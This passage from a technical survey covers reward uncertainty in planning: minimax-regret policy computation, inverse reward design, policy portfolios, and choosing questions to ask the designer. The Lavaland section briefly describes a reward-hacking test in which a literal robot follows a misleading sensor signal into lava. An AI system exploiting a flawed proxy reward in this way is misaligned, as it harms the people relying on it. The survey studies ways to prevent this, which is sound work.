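
The adversary only needs to consider rival policies that are optimal for at least one reward in R, which are called nondominated. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) uses this fact to avoid the mixed-integer programme. For a fixed rival policy g, a small linear programme finds the reward that most favours g over f. The planner can therefore solve one such programme for each nondominated policy and keep the largest regret. On random problems with three to seven states, this took about a tenth of the time of the mixed-integer version.

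The planner first has to find the nondominated policies. Regan and Boutilier developed an algorithm called πWitness to do this. It starts with a policy that is optimal for an arbitrary reward. It considers small changes to each known policy, in which the agent takes a different action once and then carries on as before. For each change, it solves a linear programme to check whether there is a reward under which the changed policy beats every policy found so far. If such a reward exists, the algorithm adds the optimal policy for that reward to its list. Regan and Boutilier prove that as long as a nondominated policy is missing from the list, some small change will lead the algorithm to one.

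The running time depends on how many nondominated policies there are, and this depends much more on the number of uncertain reward values than on the number of states. With two uncertain values per problem, πWitness found an average of three policies for 4 states and 11 for 64 states. Results for 64 states and more uncertain values were very different:

| Uncertain reward values | Average number of nondominated policies | Average running time |
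|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

Each feature with an open weight, such as wet concrete, adds another uncertain value. The more of these features a designer includes to guard against omissions, the harder the exact minimax-regret policy is to compute.

The planner often needs only a fraction of the policies. Suppose that, for every reward in R, the best policy on a partial list comes within ε of the true optimum. The computed minimax regret is then too low by at most ε, and the chosen policy's largest regret is within 2ε of the smallest possible. On problems with 256 states and six uncertain values, 500 policies brought the average error in minimax regret below 2%. Finding them took less than two hours, after which each minimax computation took less than half a second.

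### Updating the list as the reward set shrinks

πWitness does not reveal how large ε is for a partial list. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, fill this gap with an algorithm that divides R into regions according to which known policy is best. Within each region the error is convex, so it is largest at a corner. The algorithm checks the corners, adds the optimal policy for the one with the largest error, and repeats. It therefore has an error bound at every step. In their tests, 500 policies reduced the bound to well under 1% of its initial value.

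The list of policies can also change while the designer answers questions. Every answer removes some rewards from R, and some policies are then no longer optimal for any reward that remains. For example, if the designer of the delivery robot says that the pavement trip is better, the planner no longer needs the lawn policy as a rival. To test a policy, the planner uses a linear programme to search for a remaining reward under which that policy is at least as good as every other policy on the list. If there is none, it deletes the policy. It can skip this test if the reward that first justified the policy is still in R. Deleting policies makes room for new ones that matter for the smaller set of rewards, which reduces the error without slowing the computation.

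Regan and Boutilier tried this on a model of a system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands. The model has 12 uncertain reward values, and they kept less than 5% of the nondominated policies to limit each minimax computation to a second. The bound on regret stalled at about 18% of its starting level when they used a fixed list of policies, but fell to zero when they updated the list between answers.

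### Walking through the reward set

πWitness slows down as the list grows, because each of its linear programmes includes a constraint for every policy found so far. Oh and Kim (2012) avoid this in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* by using the shape of the reward set. The nondominated policies divide R into regions, and each policy is optimal in its own region. A policy's region consists of the rewards for which no change of action in any state would improve the policy. These conditions are linear inequalities, so the region's borders are easy to write down.

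The algorithm starts at any reward and finds the best policy there. It then finds the borders of that policy's region, steps just across each one, and finds the best policy on the other side. It repeats this for each new region until no unexplored borders remain. For the robot, it might start at w = −2, where the pavement policy is best. The only border inside the set is at w = −0.9, and just beyond it the lawn policy is best. The lawn policy's region extends to w = 0, so the search is complete.

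The linear programmes for finding and crossing a border do not grow with the number of known policies, so the total time is proportional to the number of policies. This made the algorithm orders of magnitude faster than πWitness in tests, but it still has to visit every region. An approximate version draws random straight lines through R and collects the policy of each region that a line crosses, without solving linear programmes for the borders. On problems with 64 states, three uncertain values and about 1,250 nondominated policies, it brought the error in minimax regret below 5% in 22 seconds, compared with 357 seconds for πWitness. However, it needed about 440 policies, while πWitness needed only 50 because it prioritises the most useful ones. A longer list slows every later minimax computation, so the faster search is not always the better choice when a designer is waiting between questions.

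### Preparing several policies

A single policy has to compromise between all the candidate rewards. The methods in three papers from 2026 still measure regret but prepare more than one course of action. They also allow for uncertainty about how the world behaves, whereas the earlier work on rewards assumes this is known.

In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) consider a finite list of models that can differ in their rewards, transitions and starting states. The true model becomes known shortly before the agent starts, but there is time to prepare only k policies in advance. A rescue team, for example, can train for only a few plans before it learns which roads are blocked. The aim is to choose the k policies so that, whichever model is true, at least one of them has low regret.

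The KAPS algorithm runs one search inside another. The outer search divides the models into k groups, and the inner search finds the best shared policy for each group by fixing actions one at a time. For each partial policy, the inner search considers the lowest regret possible in each model if the remaining actions could be chosen separately for that model. It abandons the partial policy if any of these regrets is at least as high as the regret of the best solution so far. If KAPS runs to the end, its answer is provably optimal among policies that choose one fixed action in each state.

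Lutz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for k = 1 by translating a logic puzzle into a list of models. Each variable becomes a state where the policy chooses true or false, and each clause becomes a model that gives reward only if those choices satisfy it. A policy with zero regret exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. With one policy and a five-minute limit, KAPS proved its answer optimal on 9 of 13 test problems, compared with 3 for an earlier exact method. Adding a second policy consistently produced the largest drop in regret, and eliminated it on two kinds of problem.

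*Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the rewards are known and the transition probabilities can lie anywhere in a polytope. The agent isn't told the true model, so it has to learn from experience which of its prepared policies works best. In the paper's introductory example, an actuator slips by an unknown amount between 0 and 1. The best single setting has a worst-case regret of 1/4, three settings reduce this to 1/16, and five reduce it to 1/64.

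These figures assume that the agent always uses the best policy in the portfolio, and leave out any losses incurred in finding it. Engelen and colleagues prove that checking such a figure for a given portfolio is as hard as deciding whether a statement about polynomials holds for all real numbers, even when the uncertainty at each state-action pair is independent. Their practical method is therefore not guaranteed to find the best portfolio. It divides the range of models into cells, finds a good policy for each, and groups policies with similar regrets. In a data-centre cooling problem, estimated regret fell from 14.3 with one policy to 3.9 with two and 0.8 with ten. These estimates come from random samples of models, so they can miss the worst case.

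Such a portfolio would be harder to use when the uncertainty is about the reward. A robot that tries a route learns how slippery it is, but not how much its designer minds damage to the lawn, so the evidence for choosing between policies would have to come from the designer.

Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, let a person choose from a menu of acceptable actions in each state. Their method aims to make the menus as large as possible while keeping the loss within a limit that the designer sets in advance. Both rewards and transitions may be uncertain. The limit applies to every model in the set and to every sequence of choices from the menus, even if the person chooses differently on different visits to the same state. The method limits regret instead of minimising it.

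Finding a model in which the loss exceeds the limit is NP-hard, even when the rewards are known and each menu contains one action. Song and Marrero therefore compute an upper bound on the loss and add an action to a menu only if the bound stays within the limit. Their method may reject some safe menus but never accepts an unsafe one, whereas Regan and Boutilier's approximation errs in the opposite direction.

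Their main test is choosing treatments for high blood pressure when forecasts of patients' future blood pressure and cholesterol are uncertain. They set a limit of 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, or about 11 days in full health. The patients with more than one permissible treatment represent roughly 32 million US adults, and they could certify a choice of treatments within this limit for 93.6% of these adults. When they ignored the uncertainty in the forecasts, their menus met the limit for only 0.2%.

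The forecasts in that study share parameters across years and treatments, which rules out many combinations of errors. Song and Marrero had much less success on random problems where each reward and transition had its own independent range. With any uncertainty, they could not certify a policy for any problem with eight or more states. In many of the failed cases, they proved that no policy could meet the limit. A designer who can say how the uncertain rewards depend on each other may therefore get a much stronger guarantee than one who gives each reward a separate range.

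## Inferring the intended reward from the reward that was written

Minimax regret starts from a reward set, and so far the designer has had to supply its limits. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, which derives the set, with a probability for each member, from a reward function the designer has already written. The method treats the written function as evidence about the true reward, not as its definition. The strength of the evidence depends on where the designer tested the function. If a robot behaved well in tests on grass and dirt, the function's weights for those terrains are probably sensible, but its weight for lava, which was not tested, could be anything.

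Inferring the intended reward from the written one can be compared to how people interpret language. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Similarly, a written reward is informative only in comparison with the other rewards the designer could have written.

### The observation model

Besides the written reward, the method needs a model of the training environment, a model of how the agent behaves there, and a prior over the possible true rewards. Each reward is a sum of features weighted by a vector w, so a trajectory ξ with feature counts φ(ξ) has value w · φ(ξ). The counts might record how many cells of grass and dirt the robot crosses.

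Suppose the designer writes the weights v. Let F(v) be the average feature counts of an agent that follows v in the training environment. If the true weights are w, that agent's true value is w · F(v). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers are more likely to write a function if it leads to behaviour in the training environment that is good by the true reward:

P(v | w) = exp(β w · F(v)) / Z(w)

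Z(w) = Σ_u exp(β w · F(u)), summed over every function u that the designer could have written

The number β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. At β = 0 the designer picks a function at random, and as β grows, functions that lead to poor behaviour in training become very unlikely. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each true reward after seeing the written one:

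P(w | v) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · F(v)) / Z(w)

The delivery robot's choice between lawn and pavement illustrates each part. Suppose the true lawn weight is either −2 or 0, the designer can write only one of those two values, and the robot takes the route that is better under the written weight. The designer writes −2, so the robot takes the pavement.

| True lawn weight | True value of pavement | True value of lawn | Probability of writing −2 if β = 1 | Probability of writing −2 if β = 5 |
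|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 7.29 | 6.30 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 7.29 | 8.10 | 0.31 | 0.02 |

If the two possible true weights were equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability of −2 is 0.70 with β = 1 and 0.98 with β = 5. The pavement route never touches the lawn, so exp(β w · F(v)) is the same for both weights. All the information about which weight is true comes from Z(w), which includes the lawn route the designer could have chosen but didn't.

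### Two approximations to the normalising constant

Z(w) also makes the calculation hard. The designer may have had infinitely many functions to choose from, and finding F(u) for each one requires solving a planning problem. Z(w) differs for each candidate w, so it does not cancel when the agent compares them. Statisticians call such a likelihood doubly intractable.

One approximation replaces the full sum with a random sample of functions u₁, …, u_N. The planner finds their feature counts once and reuses them for every candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it helped to add the candidate itself to the sum:

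Z(w) ≈ exp(β w · F(w)) + Σ_i exp(β w · F(u_i))

Hadfield-Menell (2021) gives a likely reason in his thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*. The largest term dominates a sum of exponentials, and no behaviour scores higher under w than the one optimal for w. Finding that behaviour requires solving one extra planning problem for each candidate.

The other approximation sums over trajectories instead of written functions:

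Z(w) ≈ (Σ_ξ exp(w · φ(ξ)))^β

This turns the problem into maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an established method for inferring a reward from demonstrations. The agent works out how it would behave in the training environment under the written reward, then treats that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times. Under this approximation, the agent no longer uses the written reward after deriving the behaviour from it, which fits the assumption that the written reward only describes good behaviour in training.

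### Why the posterior on lava equals the prior

Two candidate rewards can both assign +1 to the target, +0.1 to each cell of dirt and −0.2 to each cell of grass, but differ on lava, with one giving it a weight of 0 and the other −10. The training environment contains no lava, so every trajectory available in training has the same value under both. For example, a trajectory that crosses eight cells of dirt and one of grass before reaching the target is worth 1.6 under either reward.

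The term exp(β w · F(v)) is therefore the same for both candidates. Z(w) is also the same, because every alternative function would have led to a trajectory without lava. The written reward is equally probable under both candidates, so their relative probability remains the same as in the prior, regardless of β and the lava weight the designer wrote. In a new environment, however, the two candidates differ by 20 points on a route across two lava cells.

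If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the other weights, its distribution does not change. If the prior links them, for example because designers who dislike grass also tend to dislike lava, evidence about grass will shift that distribution a little.

The same reasoning applies to features that always occur together. Suppose two sensors both identify the target correctly throughout training, and the designer rewards only the first sensor's signal. Rewarding only the second signal would have led to the same behaviour in training, so the posterior does not favour either reward function. If the sensors later disagree, the agent has no grounds to trust the first over the second.

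Inverse reward design therefore widens the reward set exactly where the training environment did not test it. The posterior can be uncertain about lava even if the designer never thought of lava or set bounds on its weight. This works only because the designer fitted the proxy to a particular environment that the agent knows. In their work on catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues instead model the proxy as independent of the environment given the true reward.

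### Planning against the worst sample

The posterior does not make the robot careful by itself. An agent that maximises expected value would act on the posterior mean alone and ignore the spread of possible lava weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a set of weight vectors w₁, …, w_N from the posterior and plan for the worst of them. They tried two versions:

Worst case per trajectory: max_ξ min_i w_i · φ(ξ)

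Worst case per time step: max_ξ Σ_t min_i w_i · φ(s_t)

The version for whole trajectories uses one reward along the entire route, while the version for time steps can use a different reward for each cell, which makes the second version more pessimistic. For example, suppose two sampled rewards give two unfamiliar terrains weights of (−1, +1) and (+1, −1). A route that crosses one cell of each terrain scores 0 under both samples, so its worst case as a trajectory is 0, but taking the worst case at each step gives −2.

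Regan and Boutilier rejected this kind of adversary for minimax regret because it combines rewards that cannot all be true. But it did substantially better in Lavaland, the test world described below, and this choice made more difference than any other in the planner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this is because there were few samples. If the weights in the example are independent, a quarter of the posterior has both terrains at −1, but neither sample does. For each terrain, planning by time steps needs only one sample that penalises it, while planning by trajectory needs a single sample that penalises every terrain.

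Sampling also limits how cautious the agent can be. Hadfield-Menell notes that the worst case over a finite sample is near a low percentile of the posterior, which makes the rule similar to Delage and Mannor's percentile criterion. If rewards that penalise lava have 1% of the posterior probability, a set of 100 samples will include none of them about 37% of the time, and the agent may then cross the lava.

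### Reference features

Maximin depends on where each reward has its zero, and here the posterior cannot settle the matter. Adding a constant to the features in the training environment leaves the posterior unchanged, so the sampled rewards have no common zero point. The planner therefore subtracts a reference value c_i from each sampled reward before taking the minimum. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three choices:

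| Reference | Value subtracted from sample i | What the agent tends to do when very unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Reward of the starting state | Stay where it is |
| Training feature counts | w_i · F(v) | Repeat the mix of features it met in training |
| Other trajectories | log Σ_ξ exp(w_i · φ(ξ)) | Pick a route that compares well with the alternatives under every sample |

The last of these is close to minimax regret. The planner subtracts the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is a smoothed version of the exact maximum that the regret rule would subtract under each reward. A trajectory's remaining score is therefore roughly its negative regret.

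The training feature counts gave the best results in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which meant the robot could usually find a route much like those it had taken before. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. In a building with a completely different layout, matching the old mix of features might be impossible or pointless, and staying put would be safer than trying.

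### The Lavaland experiments

Lavaland is a grid world in which a robot moves in four directions across dirt and grass to reach a target. The true reward favours reaching the target quickly, staying off grass and avoiding lava. Training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass, while test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a robot that maximised the written reward with robots that used inverse reward design and planned for the worst case, each using a different approximation to Z(w). They measured the share of test runs in which the robot entered lava.

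There were four conditions:

- In the side-effects condition, the robot has a separate feature for each terrain, including lava, but the training maps contain no lava. This is an unweighted omission.
- In the reward-hacking condition, the robot has two sensors that agree in training. On lava they disagree, so that one reports the target and the other reports grass.
- In the raw-observations condition, the robot has no feature for lava. It receives 50 numbers for each cell, and the terrain determines their average and spread. The researchers fitted the written reward by linear regression to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target.
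- In the classifier condition, the robot receives the same 50 numbers, but the written reward depends on a classifier that knows only dirt, grass and target.

The robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than the literal robot in the first two conditions. The paper plots these rates as bars without printing the percentages. The pattern was essentially the same with raw observations, even though nobody had built a lava detector. Many combinations of the 50 weights fit the training behaviour about equally well, and some penalise readings typical of lava. Planning for the worst case takes those into account.

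All the robots did worse with the classifier. It has to assign each lava cell to one of three safe categories, as the delivery robot's vision system did when it classified wet concrete as pavement. With many cells on a map, there is a good chance that it labels at least one lava cell as the target, and the literal robot then heads for that cell. The inference does worse because it must find a linear reward that matches behaviour planned on classified terrain, and work out where that reward is uncertain, but the classifier's output is not a linear function of the readings. Matching the behaviour is much easier when the written reward is linear in the readings.

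These results show that the method can avoid a danger the designer forgot, but they don't show how much the added caution hurts the robot's performance on its task. A robot that never moved would have scored perfectly on this measure because it would never have entered lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also chose their planner by comparing the options on the same two kinds of feature (separate terrain indicators and paired sensors) that they later used in the proof-of-concept tests, so those test results may somewhat overstate how well the method works.

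### What the method gets wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a cautious robot avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. If the reward weight of an unfamiliar object could be anywhere from −10 to +10, planning for the worst case treats it as −10, whether it is lava or gold. The written reward cannot distinguish the two, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to getting this evidence, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed that idea.

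The prior matters most for weights that training gave no evidence about. For the weights that training tested, a poor prior may do little harm because the evidence can outweigh it. Training gave no evidence about lava, so the posterior for its weight is the same as the prior. If that prior allowed only weights between −0.1 and +0.1, the robot would cross a lava cell to save a few steps, even with every calculation done correctly. The method also requires the true reward to be among the candidates, or close to one of them, so it gives no protection when the designer omits something that none of the candidates represent.

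The simple model of the designer's mistakes is also a limitation, because it treats them as independent random errors. Real designers can make the same mistake repeatedly, such as confusing reward with long-term value, which Booth and colleagues observed. This confusion doesn't harm the inference if the written function still led to good behaviour in training, because the inference depends only on that behaviour. But if the designer never checked the behaviour, the posterior will favour rewards under which it scores well, and a high β makes this worse.

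### Writing a separate reward for each environment

A designer often has several training environments, and making one function work in all of them can take a lot of adjustment. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate function for each environment and combines them with the same observation model. Given functions v₁, …, v_N for N environments, the posterior is:

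P(w | v₁, …, v_N) ∝ P(w) · Π_n P(v_n | w, environment n)

The product assumes that the designer's errors are independent across environments. If the designer undervalues grass in all five environments for the same reason, the calculation counts one mistake as five pieces of evidence.

Hadfield-Menell reports two experiments with people recruited online. In one, 30 participants adjusted weights for five grid worlds. There were five terrain types, and no grid world contained all of them. In the other, 60 participants set four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Participants saw the trajectory that a hidden true reward would produce and tried to write a reward that reproduced it.

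Writing separate rewards took significantly less time in both experiments and led to significantly lower regret in environments outside the training set. In the grid worlds, the average ease-of-use rating rose from 2.35 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale. Using inverse reward design on the single shared function also reduced its regret there, but not to the level of the separate functions. For these comparisons the robots planned with the posterior mean, so the gain came from better estimates, not caution. The participants knew exactly what behaviour they wanted, unlike a designer who is unsure of their own utility.

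### Unfamiliar features after deployment

The original method makes its inference once, before the robot encounters anything new. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) has the robot collect the environments it encounters into batches, obtain the designer's judgements about each batch, and carry the updated posterior into the next one. If a terrain first appears in the third batch, the robot starts with a wide distribution over its reward and plans cautiously while evidence narrows that distribution. In simulated 12-by-12 grid worlds, Liampas found this method more accurate and efficient than earlier ones, and quick to adapt to new features.

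Liampas tried both the worst reward per state and the mean reward minus a multiple of its variance. The second rule can reject a cell that is certain to be good. If a cell is worth either 10 or 30 points with equal probability, its mean is 20 and its variance is 100, so with a multiplier of 0.5 it scores −30, while the worst-case rule gives it 10. The worst-case rule is easier to interpret as protection against omissions, but it depends more on which samples the planner draws.

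### Successors in 2025 and 2026

More recent work tends to start from demonstrations or preferences instead of a written reward, and to examine which features the person paid attention to. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee. The person always keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. Standard inverse reinforcement learning treats that variation as evidence that the laptop matters little, but it may only mean that the person could not attend to everything at once.

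Their model gives each feature i its own attention level β_i:

P(ξ | w) ∝ exp(Σ_i β_i w_i φ_i(ξ))

If β_i is zero, every value of w_i explains the demonstrations equally well, just as every lava weight explains the same behaviour in a world without lava. The method finds neglected features by measuring how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and comparing this with how much it varies in the behaviour of simulated robots that either pursue or ignore it. It then picks the most probable set of neglected features. The prior comes from a language model's estimates of which features are likely to matter for the task.

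Variance detects a different kind of gap than inverse reward design does. If the teacher neglected a laptop, the distances to it vary widely in the data. Lava that never appeared has no variation, so variance cannot reveal it. Inverse reward design handles that case, but it cannot detect when a person overlooked something that was present.

A follow-up paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), edits the posterior directly. The method approximates the posterior with a Gaussian, then keeps the estimates for well-taught features, flattens the distribution for neglected ones and concentrates it near zero for irrelevant ones. A language model rates how likely each feature is to be irrelevant. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, starting from the edited distribution beat starting from the standard one by up to 30.8% when the person answered only a few questions.

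Concentrating weights near zero saves effort, but it makes inverse reward design less cautious. If the language model wrongly rates wet concrete as irrelevant to a delivery, the robot becomes confident that the concrete is harmless. In Lavaland, a feature without evidence kept its full range of weights, so the robot avoided it. A designer worried about omissions should therefore apply such a filter only to features that could not plausibly cause serious harm.

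Other methods have the language model do more of the inference. *GIFT* (2026) prompts a model to compare a robot's default movements with ones that a person preferred, and to list specific motives in order of likelihood, such as keeping sharp tools away from objects that people handle. The model is not allowed to invent new features, so it cannot infer a motive that the existing features cannot express. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has language models write reward code, measures the uncertainty of its components and refines the most uncertain ones first. It also tunes the components separately with Bayesian optimisation, which searches efficiently through possible settings. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies Bayesian inference to a language model's own objective and checks how uncertain the result is.

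*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compared language models' stated beliefs with exact Bayesian calculations as evidence accumulated. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models often gave probabilities that were inconsistent with each other, and they did not reliably compute even simple posteriors. Reasoning reduced the gap in the tasks that depended on these beliefs. When planning against the worst case, errors about unlikely rewards matter most, because a dangerous reward that the model leaves off its list cannot affect the robot's route. It is safer to use the language model to propose candidate rewards and features, and to calculate their probabilities separately, than to treat its ranking of motives as a posterior.

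## Choosing which questions to ask the designer

An agent that plans for the worst case avoids everything it is unsure about, whether harmful like lava or valuable like gold. The designer could reduce this uncertainty by answering questions, but a reward function may have hundreds of unknown values, and the designer has limited patience for questions. Some methods pick the questions most likely to reduce the regret of the policy the agent is about to follow. Others try to learn the true reward as accurately as possible, so that the answers stay useful in places the agent has not yet seen.

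### Bound queries

Regan and Boutilier base their method on the bound query, which asks the designer whether the reward r(s, a) is at least b. A yes raises the lower bound on r(s, a) to b, and a no lowers the upper bound to b.

The delivery robot's lawn weight w lies between −2 and 0, which gives a minimax regret of about 0.45. If the designer answers no to "Is w at least −1?", the regret falls to zero because the pavement is better for every remaining weight. If the designer answers yes, the regret falls to about 0.08. If the designer then also answers yes to "Is w at least −0.5?", the regret falls to zero because the lawn is better for every remaining weight.

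Few people could answer such a question directly, so decision analysts turn it into a choice called a standard gamble. Suppose the designer has already given a delivery 10 points and a crushed parcel −10. The designer then chooses between a guaranteed step on the lawn and a lottery that gives a delivery with probability 0.45 and a crushed parcel with probability 0.55. The lottery is worth 4.5 − 5.5 = −1 point, so preferring the lawn implies that w is at least −1. Using the same two reference outcomes in every gamble also puts the candidate rewards on a common scale, which minimax regret requires. Wang and Boutilier (2003), in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, had already used standard gambles for one-off decisions and showed how to find the best next gamble in polynomial time.

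Because designers may confuse reward with long-term value, Regan and Boutilier suggest asking them to compare whole policies or trajectories instead. But policies are hard to compare and trajectories contain irrelevant detail, so Regan and Boutilier think summaries, such as counts of the events that earn reward, might be easier to judge.

### Picking the next question

Each question needs a state-action pair and a value b. Regan and Boutilier set b to the midpoint of the remaining range, so that either answer halves it, and they compare two rules for picking the pair. Let Δ(s, a) be the gap between the upper and lower bounds on r(s, a). The halve-largest-gap rule picks the pair with the largest gap. The current-solution rule also considers how often the relevant policies visit each pair, and picks the one with the highest score:

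max{ f(s, a) · Δ(s, a), g(s, a) · Δ(s, a) }

Here f is the occupancy measure of the current minimax-regret policy, and g is that of the policy the adversary uses against it. If neither policy visits a state-action pair, the reward for that pair cannot affect the difference between the policies' values.

Suppose the robot could also reach the door through a flower bed, which is a longer route than the pavement, and a step in the bed is worth between −10 and 0. The pavement beats this route under every reward in the set. Under the halve-largest-gap rule, the first three questions are still about the flower bed. They reduce its gap from 10 to 1.25, which is below the lawn's gap of 2, so the next question is about the lawn. The current-solution rule gives the flower bed a score of zero and starts with the lawn.

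Regan and Boutilier tested both rules on 20 random problems, each with 50 unknown rewards, using a simulated designer who answered every question correctly. With the current-solution rule, minimax regret reached zero in under 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per unknown reward. The policy was then provably optimal, even though the reward ranges still had 67.8% of their original total length. The halve-largest-gap rule narrowed the ranges further, to 15.6%, but reduced regret more slowly.

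Under the current-solution rule, the designer answered no questions about most state-action pairs and up to eight about a few of them. The rule led to a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions, but proving it near-optimal took more. Regan and Boutilier also tried planning by maximin instead of minimax regret. Except in the early stages, minimax regret with the current-solution rule did better even on worst-case value, which maximin optimises, because it led to more informative questions.

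The savings were larger in the two-server problem, which has 900 state-action pairs. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the pairs on average. Maximin with the same question rule covered just over 68%. Here, a server has to run demanding optimisations and simulations to answer each question, so asking fewer questions saves a lot of computing.

With the halve-largest-gap rule, the designer waits less between questions because the planner needs to compute minimax regret only to decide when to stop.

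### Rewards that are sums of parts

The server problem has more structure than these tests used. Its reward is the sum of what each server gains from its resources, minus the cost of moving resources. Each server can have zero to three units and face three levels of demand, which makes 12 cases per server. If the moving costs are known, 24 values determine the whole reward function.

*Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) developed question rules and planning algorithms for rewards with this additive structure and evaluated them on problems involving computing resources and assistive technology. *Minimax Regret Based Elicitation of Generalized Additive Utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2007) had already covered a more general utility model, in which the parts can share attributes. Most of the questions are local, concerning only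 a few attributes, but some must compare complete outcomes to put the parts on a common scale. In the server problem, for example, knowing that three units are worth twice as much as one to each server is not enough to determine which server's needs matter more.

### Asking what the agent may change

A designer may find it easier to say whether a change is acceptable than to give it a numerical value. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) study an agent that knows its task and environment but not which features the user minds it changing. In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch quickly. The fastest route dirties a carpet, and the alternatives involve moving boxes or opening a door.

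The agent classifies each feature as free (the agent may change it), locked (it may not) or unknown. It treats unknown features as locked until the user says they are free. To find the best safe policy, it solves the usual linear programme over occupancies m(s, a), with m(s, a) = 0 in every state where a locked or unknown feature has changed.

An unknown feature is worth asking about only if the best policy would change it under some combination of answers. An algorithm lists these relevant features by repeatedly locking some of them, solving for the best policy, and adding any feature that policy changes. In the example, the carpet, two boxes and one door are relevant, but a third box and another door are not, because no best policy would change them.

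The agent may ask one question, covering at most k features. Let u(Q, C) be the value of its best safe policy if it asks about the set Q and the features in C are the ones the user would allow it to change. The regret of a question is then measured against other questions of the same size:

MaxRegret(Q) = max_{Q′, C} [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)]

For example, suppose the delivery robot's permitted route is worth 7 points. Crossing the lawn would be worth 8 and going through a neighbour's gate 10, but the robot may ask about only one of them. If it asks about the lawn, the worst case is that only the gate is allowed, and it misses 3 points. If it asks about the gate, the worst case is that only the lawn is allowed, and it misses 1 point. It should therefore ask about the gate.

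Zhang and colleagues prove that their search finds the minimax-regret question without checking every possible one. In 1,500 simulated offices, each with ten carpets in random places, the search matched exhaustive search in less time. A heuristic that added features greedily often did as well when the agent could ask about only a few features. The search's advantage over other methods was largest when the agent could ask about four out of ten relevant features. When the agent could ask about almost all the unknown features, nearly any question worked.

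This study assumes that the agent already has a safe policy to fall back on. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), drops that assumption and aims to find a safe policy, or prove that none exists, with the fewest questions on average.

### When low regret does not carry over

A rule that chooses questions only to reduce regret saves effort by leaving much of the reward unknown, but this becomes a problem if the agent later has other policies to choose from. Suppose the designer has said that w is below −1, so the pavement has zero regret at the original depot. At a second depot, the pavement route is one step longer and worth 6.56 points. The lawn route is worth 7.2 points if w is −1 and 6.3 if w is −2. The robot's regret for staying on the pavement could be as high as 0.64, and it cannot tell from the designer's earlier answer which route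 is better.

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, discuss rules for allocating donor hearts, where the set of achievable outcomes changes with the patients, the supply of hearts and clinical practice. They point out that an accurate estimate of the utility weights transfers from one set of policies to another, but a regret bound generally does not. If the estimated utility of every outcome is within ε of the true one, the policy that looks best under the estimate is at most 2ε worse than the true best, whichever policies are available.

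They also show how to get such an estimate from minimax regret. The planner has to measure regret over every conceivable outcome profile, after scaling profiles and weights to length one, instead of only over achievable outcomes. The largest regret of an estimate û then equals half the largest squared distance between û and any weight vector u that is still possible:

MaxRegret(û) = ½ · max_u ‖û − u‖²

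In simulation, their own algorithm needed fewer questions than this version of minimax regret. It shows a person two outcome profiles that are equally good under a central estimate of the weights, so that the answer rules out a large part of the remaining weight space. If the result is not accurate enough after up to 30 such questions, the algorithm searches a fine grid of candidate profiles. The person ranks a sample of them, and the algorithm discards every candidate that the ranking shows cannot be best.

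In the user study, 26 people from academic communities compared allocation systems on six outcomes, including life years gained per donor heart, survival on the waiting list and transplant rates for disadvantaged patients. Each person answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of about 40. Life years gained received the largest average weight (0.37), followed by waiting-list survival (0.28).

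The participants judged the system's overall results, not which of two patients should receive a heart. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that questions about individual patients confuse means with ends, much as designers do when they reward a state for what it leads to. They optimised an allocation policy for the average weights and simulated it on US data from 2019. It achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for current US policy. However, the average weights also define this measure of utility, so a policy optimised for them is likely to do well. A simple policy that maximised predicted life years gained reached 92% without using the participants' answers.

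If an agent will stay in one known environment, regret-driven questions make better use of the designer's time. If the agent will be moved or its options will change, it is worth asking the extra questions needed to learn the weights themselves.

### Questions chosen for information

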